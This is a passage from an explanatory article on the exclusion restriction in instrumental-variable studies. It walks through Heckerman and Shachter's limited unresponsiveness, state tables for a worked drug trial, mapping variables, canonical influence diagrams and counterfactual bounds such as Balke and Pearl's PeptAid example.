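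In April 2026, Diegert and colleagues proposed a method that does not assume monotonicity and allows either exclusion or random assignment to fail, as long as the other holds. If the advice affects patients directly, or if the physician chooses whom to advise, the arms can differ in the recovery rate patients would have on the drug and in the rate they would have without it. The researcher sets a limit on these differences and calculates a range for the average effect on everyone, rather than on compliers.

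In the worked trial, that range is 7 to 57 points if both assumptions hold. If each recovery rate can differ by up to 3 points between the arms, the range widens to 4 to 60, and if the rates can differ by up to 7 points, its lower end reaches zero. The same approach is useful when data fail Pearl's test. If one of the sums came to 1.04, only a difference of at least 4 points between the arms could explain the data, so the researcher could start by allowing a 4-point difference instead of abandoning the study.

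Diegert and colleagues apply the method to a study of whether people go to a film because their friends have seen it. The instrument is the weather on the opening weekend, since pleasant weather keeps people out of cinemas. The treatment is an opening weekend in the bottom quarter for ticket sales, and the outcome is a second weekend in the bottom quarter. If the instrument is valid, a poor opening raises the chance of a poor second weekend by 4 to 87 percentage points.

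They relax the assumptions by limiting how much knowing a film's potential outcome could change the probability of a given kind of weather. They divide the weather measure into fifths, so each category has a probability of about 20 per cent. If that probability can vary between 18.5 and 21.5 per cent, the range includes zero. This could happen because people who skip a film to enjoy the sunshine see it the following weekend, because studios change their advertising after a poor opening, or because people learn from friends whether a film is any good, which is different from wanting to share the experience with them.

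## The decision analyst's version: limited unresponsiveness

No trial can confirm the exclusion restriction, so anyone who relies on it has to decide whether to believe it. In 1995 Heckerman and Shachter restated the assumption for someone in that position. In their example, a physician is about to advise one patient and needs to know what the advice could change. Heckerman and Shachter described the choice in terms of acts, consequences and states of the world, the three ideas on which the statistician Leonard Savage had based decision theory in 1954.

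### Savage's omelet

Savage imagined a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth still in its shell. The sixth may be bad. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away.

| | Into the bowl | Into a saucer | Throw it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good egg | Omelet of six eggs | Omelet of six eggs, saucer to wash | Omelet of five eggs, one good egg wasted |
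| Bad egg | No omelet, five good eggs wasted | Omelet of five eggs, saucer to wash | Omelet of five eggs |

The columns are acts the cook can choose, and the rows are states of the world the cook can't control. Each cell is a consequence. The act and the state fully determine it, so the cook is unsure of the consequence only because the egg may be good or bad. The act does not affect the state, since opening an egg doesn't change whether it is bad.

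A smoker deciding whether to quit has no test like the cook's saucer, which reveals the state. If the only consequences that matter are getting lung cancer or not, there are four possible states: cancer either way, cancer neither way, cancer only if she continues, and cancer only if she quits. If she quits and stays healthy, she will never learn whether continuing would have given her cancer.

Each act could lead to any of the consequences, so k consequences and a acts allow at most kᵃ states. The smoker has two acts and two consequences, which allow at most 2² = 4 states. A state is much like a set of potential outcomes, and Heckerman and Shachter trace the idea of an unobservable state to Neyman's work on farm plots. But a state covers only what would happen under the available acts, which will matter for compliers.

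### Sixteen states for one recommendation

The physician has two acts, recommending the drug or advising against it. There are four consequences, because the patient may or may not take the drug and may or may not recover. A state specifies the consequence of each act, so there are 4² = 16 states. The last column shows how many of every 100 patients in the worked trial are in each state.

| State | If advised to take it | If advised against it | Patients |
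|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Complier, helped | Takes it, cured | Doesn't take it, not cured | 20 |
| 2. Complier, hurt | Takes it, not cured | Doesn't take it, cured | 5 |
| 3. Complier, always cured | Takes it, cured | Doesn't take it, cured | 15 |
| 4. Complier, never cured | Takes it, not cured | Doesn't take it, not cured | 10 |
| 5. Defier, helped | Doesn't take it, not cured | Takes it, cured | 0 |
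| 6. Defier, hurt | Doesn't take it, cured | Takes it, not cured | 0 |
| 7. Defier, always cured | Doesn't take it, cured | Takes it, cured | 0 |
| 8. Defier, never cured | Doesn't take it, not cured | Takes it, not cured | 0 |
| 9. Always-taker, cured | Takes it, cured | Takes it, cured | 18 |
| 10. Always-taker, not cured | Takes it, not cured | Takes it, not cured | 2 |
| 11. Never-taker, not cured | Doesn't take it, not cured | Doesn't take it, not cured | 24 |
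| 12. Never-taker, cured | Doesn't take it, cured | Doesn't take it, cured | 6 |
| 13. Ruled out | Takes it, cured | Takes it, not cured | 0 |
| 14. Ruled out | Takes it, not cured | Takes it, cured | 0 |
| 15. Ruled out | Doesn't take it, not cured | Doesn't take it, cured | 0 |
| 16. Ruled out | Doesn't take it, cured | Doesn't take it, not cured | 0 |

In rows 13 to 16, the patient's uptake is the same under both recommendations, but her recovery is not. The patients in rows 13 and 14 always take the drug. The patient in row 13 recovers only if the physician recommends it, perhaps because she finishes the course of pills only when advised to. The patient in row 14 recovers only if advised against the drug, perhaps because a recommendation makes her careless about other precautions. The patients in rows 15 and 16 never take the drug. The patient in row 15 recovers only if advised against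 it, perhaps because refusing a recommended drug leaves her too anxious to sleep. The patient in row 16 recovers only if the physician recommends it, like the never-takers from earlier sections who quit smoking after a frightening consultation.

Heckerman and Shachter's physician gives these four states a probability of zero. This is their form of the exclusion restriction. It does not rule out the defiers in rows 5 to 8, so it does not include monotonicity. Those rows are empty here because the worked trial also assumes monotonicity.

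Given both assumptions, the trial's counts determine rows 9 to 12 but only partly determine the first four rows. Of the 50 compliers, 35 recover if advised to take the drug and 20 if advised against it, so row 1 has 15 more patients than row 2. Row 1 could contain anywhere from 15 to 30 patients, and 20 is one possible choice.

A physician who expects the next patient to resemble those in the trial can treat the column as probabilities, with a 20 per cent chance that the patient is in row 1. The table also shows the effect of recommending the drug, which adds a cure in rows 1, 6, 13 and 16 and prevents one in rows 2, 5, 14 and 15. The intention-to-treat effect is therefore 20 − 5 = 15 extra cures per hundred patients.

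### The definition and the question behind it

Heckerman and Shachter call the general condition limited unresponsiveness. Let X be the variables that the decision might affect, and let Y be the limiting variables, the ones through which any effect must pass. (Y is not the outcome here, as it was in Y(z,d).) Write X[S,a] for the value of X in state S if the decision maker chooses act a. Then X is unresponsive to the decision in states limited by Y if, for every possible state S and every pair of acts a₁ and a₂,

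Y[S,a₁] = Y[S,a₂] ⟹ X[S,a₁] = X[S,a₂]

For the physician, X is the cure (c), Y is uptake (t), and the acts are the two recommendations (r). In rows 1 to 8, uptake differs between the two acts, so the condition places no restriction on the cure. In rows 9 to 12, both uptake and the cure are the same under both acts, so the condition holds. In rows 13 to 16, uptake is the same but the cure differs, so the condition fails.

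If there are no limiting variables, X is called "unresponsive" when, in each state, it is the same under every act. A patient's genotype is unresponsive to the physician's advice, but her recovery is not, because the advice changes it in rows 1 and 2.

To check the condition, the physician can ask, "If my advice won't change whether this patient takes the drug, could it still change whether she recovers?" If the answer is no, the condition holds. In a later paper, *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, Shachter and Heckerman give a similar definition, in which the decision can't affect the uncertain variable without also changing one of the limiting variables.

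Heckerman and Shachter report that, in their experience, decision makers are comfortable answering such questions, but comfortable decision makers can still answer incorrectly. A physician in the flu-letter experiment could easily have said no without considering that a reminder might lead her to warn patients she would have vaccinated anyway about crowds. The table makes this mistake less likely because the physician has to consider always-takers and never-takers separately.

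Under this definition, the assumption is also a belief held by a particular person, so two physicians can disagree about row 16 even if both understand the condition. But it is a strong belief, because it has to hold in every state the physician considers possible. A physician who thinks there is a 3 per cent chance that the patient is in row 16 has to reject the assumption, and can then estimate only a range for the complier effect, as in the previous section.

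### Checking one outcome at a time

A set of outcomes is unresponsive in states limited by uptake only if every outcome in the set is. The physician therefore has to check each outcome that matters to the patient separately, and the condition may hold for some but not others.

Even if the physician is satisfied that the advice affects recovery only through uptake, the assumption may fail for other outcomes. It probably holds for side effects if they come from the drug's chemistry, but perhaps not if patients report more nausea after a physician has warned them about it. It holds for money if the only expense is the price of the drug, but fails if a recommendation comes with a follow-up appointment that the patient has to pay for even if she refuses the drug. It is likely to fail for worry, because a never-taker may worry after refusing a drug that her doctor urged her to take. It is also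 likely to fail for trust, because an always-taker who does well on a drug that her doctor advised against may not come back.

An analyst can still use the trial to estimate the drug's effect on recovery. But a physician who also cares about the patient's worry and trust can't judge the advice only by how many more patients take the drug.

### Adding limiting variables

If an outcome fails the condition, the physician may be able to fix this by adding limiting variables. When uptake is the only limiting variable, the never-takers who quit smoking violate the condition. If smoking is also a limiting variable, they don't violate it, because the advice changes their smoking and the condition applies only when all the limiting variables stay the same. Counting pills, as suggested earlier, works the same way. Adding a limiting variable can never make an outcome fail, since it can only reduce the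 number of cases to which the condition applies.

Adding smoking to the limiting set makes the assumption less useful, though. Once the advice can work through both the drug and smoking, its effect on recovery no longer shows what the drug does. In the extreme case, the physician could add the recommendation itself to the set. The assumption would then hold for every outcome and rule nothing out, because two acts with the same recommendation are the same act here.

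If the advice affects recovery while uptake stays the same, adding the patient's age or genotype can't make the condition hold. The advice doesn't change either of them, so the condition still fails in the same cases. Adjusting for such variables can't make the exclusion restriction true, though it can help when assignment isn't random, as in the heart-attack study.

Limited unresponsiveness is also transitive, which lets the physician divide a hard question into easier ones. Suppose the advice can affect recovery only by changing the level of the drug in the patient's blood, and can affect that level only by changing whether she takes the drug. Then it can affect recovery only by changing whether she takes the drug, because if her uptake is the same under both recommendations, so are her blood level and her recovery. Dividing the question can also show where the assumption is weak. A pharmacologist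 might accept that the advice affects recovery only through blood level but doubt that it affects blood level only through uptake, because some patients take half the pills.

### Restricting only some patients or some decisions

Heckerman and Shachter describe two ways to weaken the definition. One is to apply it to only some values of the limiting variable. For example, the physician can require the cure to stay the same only when the patient would not take the drug under either recommendation. This rules out rows 15 and 16 but allows rows 13 and 14, so it restricts never-takers but not always-takers. Hirano and colleagues considered this version more plausible for the flu letters.

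Sometimes the weaker version is enough because the design leaves no always-takers. In an Indonesian experiment, researchers randomly chose villages to receive vitamin A supplements for infants, and nobody in the other villages received any. *Instrumental Variables Analysis of Randomized Experiments with One-Sided Noncompliance* (Lee, Feller and Rabe-Hesketh, 2023) reanalyses data on 23,682 of these infants and states the exclusion restriction for never-takers only.

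| | Infants | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement villages, received it | 9,675 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Supplement villages, did not receive it | 2,419 | 34 | 14.1 |
| Other villages | 11,588 | 74 | 6.4 |

In the table of sixteen states, only rows 1 to 4, 11, 12, 15 and 16 are possible in this experiment, so the exclusion restriction only has to rule out rows 15 and 16. It requires that the 2,419 infants who missed the supplement would have fared the same in a village without the programme. On that assumption, Lee and colleagues estimate that the supplement prevented about 3.2 deaths per 1,000 compliers. Comparing infants who received the supplement with those who missed it in the supplement villages would suggest about 13 per 1,000, but families that missed it probably differed in other ways.

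The other way to weaken the definition is to apply it to some decisions and hold the rest fixed. Suppose the physician can also pay the patient to take the drug. Heckerman and Shachter note that a small payment probably affects recovery only through uptake, but that a patient could spend a large one on better health care. With a large payment, the condition fails for the two decisions together, because an always-taker might recover only if paid. It may still hold for the recommendation alone, which the physician checks by comparing the two recommendations only when the payment is the same for both.

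### Why it differs from conditional independence

Comparing patients with the same uptake is not a valid test of the condition. Even if advice affects recovery only through uptake, patients who took the drug can recover at different rates depending on which advice they heard, as the worked trial shows. In statistical terms, recovery need not be conditionally independent of advice given uptake. Heckerman and Shachter wrote that limited unresponsiveness implies conditional independence in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, a 1994 forerunner of the 1995 papers, but they reversed this in 1995.

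No patient in the trial is in rows 13 to 16, so the condition holds in every possible state. Yet among those who took the drug, 76 per cent of patients advised to take it recovered, compared with 90 per cent of those advised against it. The two groups come from different rows:

| Took the drug | Rows | Patients | Cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advised to take it | 1–4, 9, 10 | 70 | 20 + 15 + 18 = 53 |
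| Advised against it | 9, 10 | 20 | 18 |

All 20 patients in the second group are always-takers, while the first group also includes 50 compliers, who recover less often. If the physician learns that a patient took the drug, the advice the patient heard is therefore a clue to whether the patient is an always-taker or a complier, even though the advice could affect recovery only through uptake.

Limited unresponsiveness compares one person under two acts, and only if her uptake would be the same under both, rather than different people who end up with the same uptake, as conditional independence does.

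A variable can also be independent of a decision and still respond to it. Suppose someone bets on the toss of a fair coin, and the person tossing it doesn't know the bet. The chance of winning is one half whether the bet is on heads or tails, so winning is independent of the bet. But winning responds to the bet, because in each state of the world, heads or tails, one bet wins and the other loses. Shachter and Heckerman note that researchers often wrongly assume that independence implies unresponsiveness.

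The same thing could happen unnoticed in the worked trial. In the earlier example, the advice helps one always-taker and keeps another ill. One of these patients falls in row 13 and the other in row 14, but none of the trial's counts change.

Anything unresponsive to a decision is independent of it. If the act never changes a variable, we learn nothing about that variable from knowing the act. This relies on Savage's rule that the act is unrelated to the state, which random assignment makes true in a trial.

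### How the available decisions change the assumption

Heckerman and Shachter describe the exclusion restriction of Angrist, Imbens and Rubin as an instance of limited unresponsiveness. Whether the two are equivalent depends on which decisions the physician can make. The following comparison is an inference from the two definitions, not a result from either paper.

The 1996 restriction, as Imbens and Wooldridge (2007) state it, applies to every pair of assignments and every level of uptake, so it restricts compliers too. When the recommendation is the only decision, limited unresponsiveness is much weaker. It restricts always-takers and never-takers but not compliers, because their uptake always changes with the recommendation.

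Some compliers in the earlier example recover because the recommendation reassures them. If the drug does nothing for one of these patients, she is still in row 1, labelled "helped", along with patients whom the drug cured. Heckerman and Shachter describe row 1 as a patient helped by the treatment, but with only these two acts, we can conclude only that the recommendation helped her.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to know what the drug does, rather than whether to recommend it. If the Indonesian programme also included visits from health workers, the visits may have prevented some of the 3.2 deaths per 1,000 compliers.

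Adding an act gives the physician more pairs to compare, so the condition becomes harder to satisfy. Suppose the physician could also say nothing about the drug, and the reassured patient would take it unless advised against it. She then takes the drug under both silence and a recommendation, but recovers only under the recommendation, so she now violates the condition. With three acts there are 4³ = 64 states, and 28 of them satisfy it. But the condition still doesn't rule out a reassured complier, who takes the drug only if advised to. Her uptake is the same under silence and advice against the drug, but neither reassures her, so her recovery is the same too.

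To cover every complier, the physician needs a decision that sets uptake directly. Heckerman and Shachter add one in which the physician gives the patient the drug, withholds it, or leaves the choice to her. These three options and the two recommendations combine to make six acts. The table compares a complier whom the drug cures with one whom reassurance cures.

| Advice | Drug | Uptake | Cured by the drug | Cured by reassurance |
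|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take it | Patient chooses | Yes | Recovers | Recovers |
| Take it | Given | Yes | Recovers | Recovers |
| Take it | Withheld | No | Stays ill | Recovers |
| Against it | Patient chooses | No | Stays ill | Stays ill |
| Against it | Given | Yes | Recovers | Stays ill |
| Against it | Withheld | No | Stays ill | Stays ill |

The first patient satisfies the condition because she recovers in exactly the rows where uptake is "yes". The second violates it because, if the physician withholds the drug, her uptake is "no" whatever the advice, but she recovers only if advised to take it. The physician can now combine either uptake with either recommendation for every patient, so requiring recovery to be unresponsive to both decisions in states limited by uptake restores the full 1996 assumption.

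The extra decision also divides some of the original rows. The 18 always-takers in row 9 would recover under either recommendation, but some might recover without the drug and others might not. This difference doesn't affect what happens if the physician can only choose a recommendation, but it would put the two groups in different states if the physician could also withhold the drug. With six acts there are 256 possible states, and the condition leaves 16, because each of the four types of response to advice can be combined with each of the four ways that recovery can depend on the drug.

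The enlarged condition also restricts how the physician sets uptake. In the conference paper, Heckerman and Shachter suggest that secretly injecting the drug would be acceptable if it has no placebo effect, but that physically forcing a patient to take it might not be, because the force could make her worse. The 1996 assumption covers only differences in advice. Differences in how the patient is given the drug fall under a separate assumption in that framework, that the treatment has only one version.

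In the conference paper, a decision counts as setting uptake directly only if adding it preserves every limited unresponsiveness that held before. When the recommendation is the only decision, the recovery of the complier cured by reassurance is unresponsive to it in states limited by uptake. This stops being true once the physician can also withhold the drug and leave the reassurance intact. No decision can therefore count as setting her uptake directly, so a physician who assumes that one exists has already assumed that advice affects compliers only through the drug.

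## Causes, direct interventions and mapping variables

Heckerman and Shachter introduced limited unresponsiveness to define a cause. They call a set of variables C a cause of x, with respect to the decisions D, if x is unresponsive to D in states limited by C and this stops being true when we drop any variable from C.

Suppose the recommendation is the only decision and x is the cure. Under the exclusion restriction, the cure is unresponsive to the recommendation in states limited by uptake. Without that limit, the cure would be unresponsive only if it were the same under both recommendations in every possible state. But the compliers in rows 1 and 2 of the state table recover under one recommendation and not the other, so uptake can't be dropped. Taking the drug is therefore a cause of the cure with respect to the recommendation.

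The recommendation is also a cause of the cure, because holding it fixed leaves nothing to vary. The recommendation and uptake together aren't a cause, because either is enough alone. If the consultation makes some never-takers quit smoking and recover, uptake alone is no longer enough, and the cause becomes uptake and smoking together.

For the cure to be a cause of uptake, uptake would have to stay the same whenever the cure does. A complier in row 3 recovers under either recommendation but takes the drug under only one, so the cure is not a cause of uptake, and the definition gives the right direction. In simpler problems, the definition can fail to give a direction. In the earlier bet on a coin toss, matching the coin and winning always go together, so each counts as a cause of the other. If the person tossing the coin might cheat, so that a matching bet could lose, then matching is a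 cause of winning, but winning is not a cause of matching.

The definition has a more serious weakness when the recommendation is the only decision. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the drug does nothing and the advice helps compliers only by reassuring them. Their uptake and recovery change together, so uptake counts as a cause of the cure, and a physician using the definition would credit the drug with the effect of the reassurance. Adding a decision to give or withhold the drug corrects this. The recommendation alone is then the cause of the cure with respect to both decisions, because nobody's recovery depends on the drug once the advice is fixed.

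### Whether causes should depend on what we can do

The useless pill stops being a cause when the physician gains an option, even though the pill has not changed. Heckerman and Shachter accept that causes depend on the available decisions, and even consider this an advantage.

Their main example is the gene mentioned earlier, which influences how patients react both to advice and to the drug. Because no recommendation changes a patient's genes, adding the gene to the limiting variables makes no difference, so a cause never needs to include it. The gene is therefore not a cause of uptake or of the cure with respect to the recommendation, even though it is statistically related to both.

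If the physician can also offer gene therapy, the recommendation and the gene together become a cause of uptake. Uptake and the gene together become a cause of the cure, but only if the therapy has no side effects on recovery. Shachter and Heckerman point out that if it does, the cause is uptake and the therapy together, because the therapy could still affect the patient in other ways even with uptake and the gene fixed.

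Most people would say that the gene influenced recoveries all along. Heckerman and Shachter answer that a physician who can't change the gene can choose a recommendation without knowing whether the gene causes anything. They also answer that the decisions don't have to be available, or even possible. In the conference paper, they explain that anyone who wants to discuss the gene as a cause can imagine a therapy that alters it.

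The second answer also covers causes outside anyone's control. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, lists the problem of such causes among the standard objections to the theory he and Peter Menzies proposed in 1993, which ties the concept of causation to our ability to act. Critics say that such a theory can't explain how the earth's movement around the sun causes the seasons, that it makes causation depend on the existence of human beings, and that it is circular because acting already means causing something. Menzies and Price answered the charge of circularity by arguing that people learn what it is to bring something about by doing it, before they have any concept of cause.

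These objections apply less to Heckerman and Shachter because their aim is more modest. In 1994, they asked what people use the notion of causality for, rather than what causality is, and answered that it lets a decision maker predict the effects of an intervention. This answer allows causes to exist even when there is nobody to make decisions.

When we test a causal claim by imagining a decision, we still have to choose which decision to imagine. Heckerman and Shachter ask whether gender causes breast cancer. Someone might believe that changing an embryo's chromosomes at conception would alter the risk, but that a sex-change operation at birth would not. Heckerman and Shachter conclude that the unqualified claim "gender causes breast cancer" makes no sense for this person. But the example may only show that the word "gender" covers two variables, chromosomes and anatomy. If we separate them,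 this person can say that chromosomes are a cause and anatomy isn't. A researcher can similarly separate academic from vocational study instead of asking about "a year of education".

Their example of a gas is harder to explain away. An insulated cylinder has a lid that can slide up and down. Putting weights on the lid sets the pressure and the volume adjusts, so pressure is a cause of volume. Fixing the lid at a chosen height sets the volume and the pressure adjusts, so volume is a cause of pressure. An experimenter can't do both at once, and the gas and the two quantities are the same in both cases, so only the choice of decision determines which quantity is the cause.

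*Causal Projectivism, Agency, and Objectivity* (Popa, 2016) asks whether theories based on agency would allow people with different abilities to make conflicting causal claims that are all true. Under Heckerman and Shachter's definition, two people who can each do only one of these things to the cylinder would not conflict if each said which decision their claim refers to.

### Direct and atomic interventions

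Heckerman and Shachter call a decision a direct intervention on a variable if the decision can change that variable and can change the other variables in the problem only by changing it. In the worked trial, the recommendation is a direct intervention on uptake. If the physician added worry to the problem and the recommendation worried some never-takers, it would no longer be a direct intervention on uptake, even though it still affected recovery only through uptake.

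By this definition, paying patients £10 to take the drug is also a direct intervention on uptake. Paying them £5,000 is not, because an always-taker could spend the money on better care. The payment doesn't affect never-takers' outcomes, since they never collect it. Whether a payment is small enough depends on the patient, because £200 might make no difference to a rich patient's health but buy a poor patient a month of better food.

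Giving the drug secretly is also a direct intervention on uptake if the drug has no placebo effect. But suppose the drug works only because patients know they have taken it. An always-taker who knowingly swallows the pills will recover. If the physician hides the drug in her food instead, she will stay ill. Uptake is "yes" in both cases and she recovers only in the first, so giving this drug secretly is not a direct intervention on uptake.

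An atomic intervention is a direct intervention on a single variable, where the options are to do nothing or to set the variable to any one of its values. The earlier decision to give the drug, withhold it or leave the choice to the patient is an atomic intervention. The £10 payment isn't, because a patient can turn it down.

Pearl treated the atomic intervention as a basic notion that needs no definition. Heckerman and Shachter object that nobody can recognise one without already knowing some causes and effects. Giving someone a large sum of money and telling him that it is stolen makes him wealthy, but if he minds where the money came from, it also affects his happiness in ways other than through his wealth. Shachter and Heckerman make the same point with W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for wealth and receives it through the death of his son.

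A definition doesn't completely remove the difficulty. Suppose a physician predicts that most patients would recover if they took the drug, then tests this by forcing some to take it, and few recover. The physician could reply that force is not a genuine intervention on uptake, because it harms patients in its own right. The reply may be correct, but a physician who gives it after every disappointing result can never be proved wrong. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, prove a general version of this. If an action counts as an intervention only when it has the effects that the model predicts for that intervention, every model that fits the data collected without interventions will also pass every experiment. They also show that any rule for matching actions to interventions is circular in this way if it satisfies four desirable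 requirements.

Heckerman and Shachter's definition helps if the physician applies it before seeing the results, because the physician must then say whether force could change the recovery of a patient who would have taken the drug anyway. If the physician says no and then finds that force makes such patients worse, the physician was wrong about force or about the drug and can't explain the result away. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) avoids the circularity differently. It starts with a set of elementary actions and defines the causal structure so that each action changes the mechanism behind only one variable.

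### Mapping variables

Heckerman and Shachter use mapping variables to describe how a patient would respond to each option. A mapping variable is an uncertain variable whose values are the possible ways one variable can depend on another. The mapping variable t(r) describes how uptake depends on the recommendation, and its values are complier, defier, always-taker and never-taker. The mapping variable c(t) describes how the cure depends on uptake, and its values are "helped" (cured only with the drug), "hurt" (cured only without it), "always cured" and "never cured".

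The variable c(t) is not always well defined. If the physician can only choose a recommendation, an always-taker takes the drug under every available act, so the state of the world specifies what happens to her with the drug but not what would happen without it. For a never-taker, the state specifies only what happens without the drug.

| State | What the state specifies | Possible values of c(t) |
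|---|---|---|
| 9. Always-taker, cured | Recovers with the drug | Helped or always cured |
| 10. Always-taker, not cured | Stays ill with the drug | Hurt or never cured |
| 11. Never-taker, not cured | Stays ill without the drug | Helped or never cured |
| 12. Never-taker, cured | Recovers without the drug | Hurt or always cured |

(The journal paper's text places always-takers in states 10 and 11, but its own table has them in states 9 and 10.)

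Heckerman and Shachter allow c(t) only if the decisions include an atomic intervention on uptake, because the act and the state must together determine every consequence. Each of these four states then divides into two, giving the 16 combinations of type and response counted earlier.

Mapping variables provide another way to state the exclusion restriction. Heckerman and Shachter prove that the cure is unresponsive to the decisions in states limited by uptake if and only if c(t) is unresponsive to them. So the physician can ask whether advice could change how the patient responds to the drug, instead of whether it could affect recovery when uptake stays the same. The restriction fails for the earlier complier, whom the advice reassures and for whom the drug does nothing, because the advice changes her c(t). If the physician recommends the drug, the patient recovers with or without it, so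 c(t) is "always cured". If the physician advises against it, the patient stays ill with or without it, so c(t) is "never cured".

### Canonical form and Pearl's equations

Decision analysts draw problems like the physician's as influence diagrams, with squares for decisions, ovals for uncertain variables and arrows for dependence. Heckerman and Shachter say a diagram is in canonical form if every variable that responds to a decision is downstream of a decision, and every variable downstream of a decision is fully determined by its immediate predecessors. All the uncertainty is then in variables that no decision can affect.

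The physician can convert a diagram to canonical form by adding mapping variables. The recommendation and t(r) then determine uptake, while uptake and c(t) determine the cure. If the physician can't set uptake, c(t) isn't available, but the physician can instead use c(r), which describes how the cure depends on the recommendation. The table divides 100 patients in the worked trial by t(r) and c(r), and 20 of them are again in row 1.

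| | Cured only if advised to take it | Cured only if advised against it | Cured either way | Cured neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complier | 20 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Always-taker | 0 | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| Never-taker | 0 | 0 | 6 | 24 |

The four zeros are the exclusion restriction, and the missing row for defiers is monotonicity.

Ronald Howard developed an earlier version of canonical form to calculate how much a decision maker should pay for information. Before deciding whether to quit, a smoker can't find out whether she will get lung cancer, because that may depend on her decision. But how her risk of cancer depends on smoking is already fixed, and a test of her lung tissue might reveal something about it.

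Canonical form is closely related to Pearl's structural equations. Pearl writes each variable as a function of its direct causes, any atomic intervention on it and a random disturbance, ε, that represents everything else:

t = f(r, t̂, ε₁)

c = g(t, ĉ, ε₂)

Here t̂ and ĉ are atomic interventions on uptake and on the cure. The exclusion restriction is that r does not appear in the second equation. Heckerman and Shachter show that if every variable has an atomic intervention, the disturbances correspond to mapping variables. The first disturbance is the patient's type, and the second, ε₂, is her response to the drug. A physician who has to put a probability on ε₂ can therefore answer a definite question, such as how likely the drug would be to help this patient.

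Pearl also requires the disturbances to be independent, but a patient's type and her response to the drug are often related. In the worked trial, 90 per cent of always-takers recover with the drug, compared with 70 per cent of compliers. Pearl can handle this by adding a common cause, such as the gene. Canonical form allows mapping variables to be related. Balke and Pearl also allow this in *Counterfactual Probabilities* (1994), where they call mapping variables "response functions".

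Heckerman and Shachter compare how many probabilities each approach needs if the gene has two versions.

| Approach | What needs probabilities | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl's structural equations | The gene (1), uptake as a function of advice and gene (15), the cure as a function of uptake and gene (15) | 31 |
| Balke and Pearl's model, without the gene | The 16 combinations of type and response | 15 |
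| Canonical form | The gene (1), the patient's type given each version of the gene (2 × 3), her response given each version (2 × 3) | 13 |

Pearl's approach needs the most probabilities because its disturbances also describe what each patient would do with the other version of the gene. There are four combinations of advice and gene, so uptake can depend on them in 2⁴ = 16 ways, which require 15 probabilities. A physician who can't change anyone's genes has no use for this information. Canonical form needs fewer probabilities than Balke and Pearl's model because it also assumes that the gene accounts for the entire relationship between type and response. Without that assumption, a canonical diagram that included the gene would also need 31 probabilities, one fewer than the 2 × 16 combinations of gene, type and response.

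In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) present their model as a successor to Howard's version of canonical form. They extend the rule about uncertainty to variables upstream of the decision, so they can ask how the best decision would change if one of those variables were different. For example, they use this to study whether an algorithm that predicts car accidents has an incentive to respond to a person's race.

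### What would have happened to a patient who recovered

Heckerman and Shachter developed canonical form partly to answer counterfactual questions. For example, suppose a physician recommends the drug, and the patient takes it and recovers. What is the chance that the patient would have recovered if the physician had advised against it?

Their method makes a second copy of the recommendation, uptake and the cure to represent what would have happened. The mapping variables need no second copy, because the advice can't change them. In the worked trial, the facts about the patient leave only three possible states:

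| State | Patients per 100 | If advised against the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Complier, helped | 20 | Stays ill |
| 3. Complier, always cured | 15 | Recovers |
| 9. Always-taker, cured | 18 | Recovers |

Of these 53 patients, 33 would also have recovered on the opposite advice, so the answer is 33/53, or about 62 per cent. That is higher than the 44 per cent recovery rate in the arm advised against the drug, because her recovery is evidence that she belongs to one of the groups that do well.

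The trial does not determine this answer, because row 1 could contain anywhere from 15 to 30 patients. The table compares 15 and 30 with the 20 placed there.

| | Fewest helped | As above | Most helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliers helped | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| Compliers hurt | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Compliers always cured | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Compliers never cured | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Cured per 100, advised to take it | 59 | 59 | 59 |
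| Cured per 100, advised against it | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Chance that she would have recovered anyway | 38/53 (72%) | 33/53 (62%) | 23/53 (43%) |

The trial data are therefore consistent with any answer from 43 to 72 per cent, and a larger trial wouldn't narrow the range. This uncertainty doesn't affect a physician's choice of advice for a new patient, because in every column the patient has a 59 per cent chance of recovery under one recommendation and 44 per cent under the other. This is why Heckerman and Shachter consider an ordinary influence diagram adequate for making decisions but not for questions about what would have happened.

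Such questions can still matter for later decisions. Heckerman and Shachter noted in 1994 that the same calculation can predict what will happen if the relationships between the variables don't change over time. Suppose the patient who recovered catches the same illness a year later. If her type and her response to the drug haven't changed, she will recover if the physician recommends the drug again, but has only a 43 to 72 per cent chance if the physician advises against it. This assumption would fail if the first course of treatment left her immune or if the drug had stopped working for her.

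Her family might ask about the drug instead of the advice. Would she have recovered if she had not taken it? The range for this question is wider, from 9 to 72 per cent, because the trial has no data on always-takers without the drug. Of the 18 always-takers who recovered, any number from none to all could have recovered without it.

Both ranges depend on the assumption that there are no defiers. Balke and Pearl derived formulas for the narrowest possible limits without that assumption, using only random assignment and the exclusion restriction. These formulas give a range of 6 to 75 per cent for either question in the worked trial.

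The limits can be much tighter in other cases. Balke and Pearl invented a lawsuit about an antacid called PeptAid, whose marketer sent free samples to a random tenth of the households in a city. A man who received the sample, took the drug and developed an ulcer sues both the marketer and the manufacturer. The defence shows that the drug lowers the risk of ulcers by at least 15 percentage points on average. But the same data show that at most 7 per cent of people like the plaintiff would have developed an ulcer if they had not received the sample, and the same limit applies if they had not taken the drug. The drug therefore almost certainly harmed him, even though it lowers the average risk.

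The limit is this tight because of the exclusion restriction. Of every 100 people, 32 would avoid both the drug and an ulcer if they received no sample, and 67 would avoid the drug but develop an ulcer if they received the sample. Nobody can belong to both groups, because the sample would then have given them an ulcer without their taking the drug, which the exclusion restriction rules out. The two groups therefore account for 99 people. Neither can include anyone who would take the drug and develop an ulcer with the sample, and also develop an ulcer without it, so there is at most 1 such person in every 100. Since 14 in every 100 would take the drug and develop an ulcer if they received the sample, at most 1/14 of them, or about 7 per cent, would also have developed an ulcer without it. If the sample could cause ulcers in another way, perhaps by leading people to put off seeing a doctor,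 the two groups could overlap and the plaintiff would lose his best evidence.

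## Whether the assumption needs unobservable types

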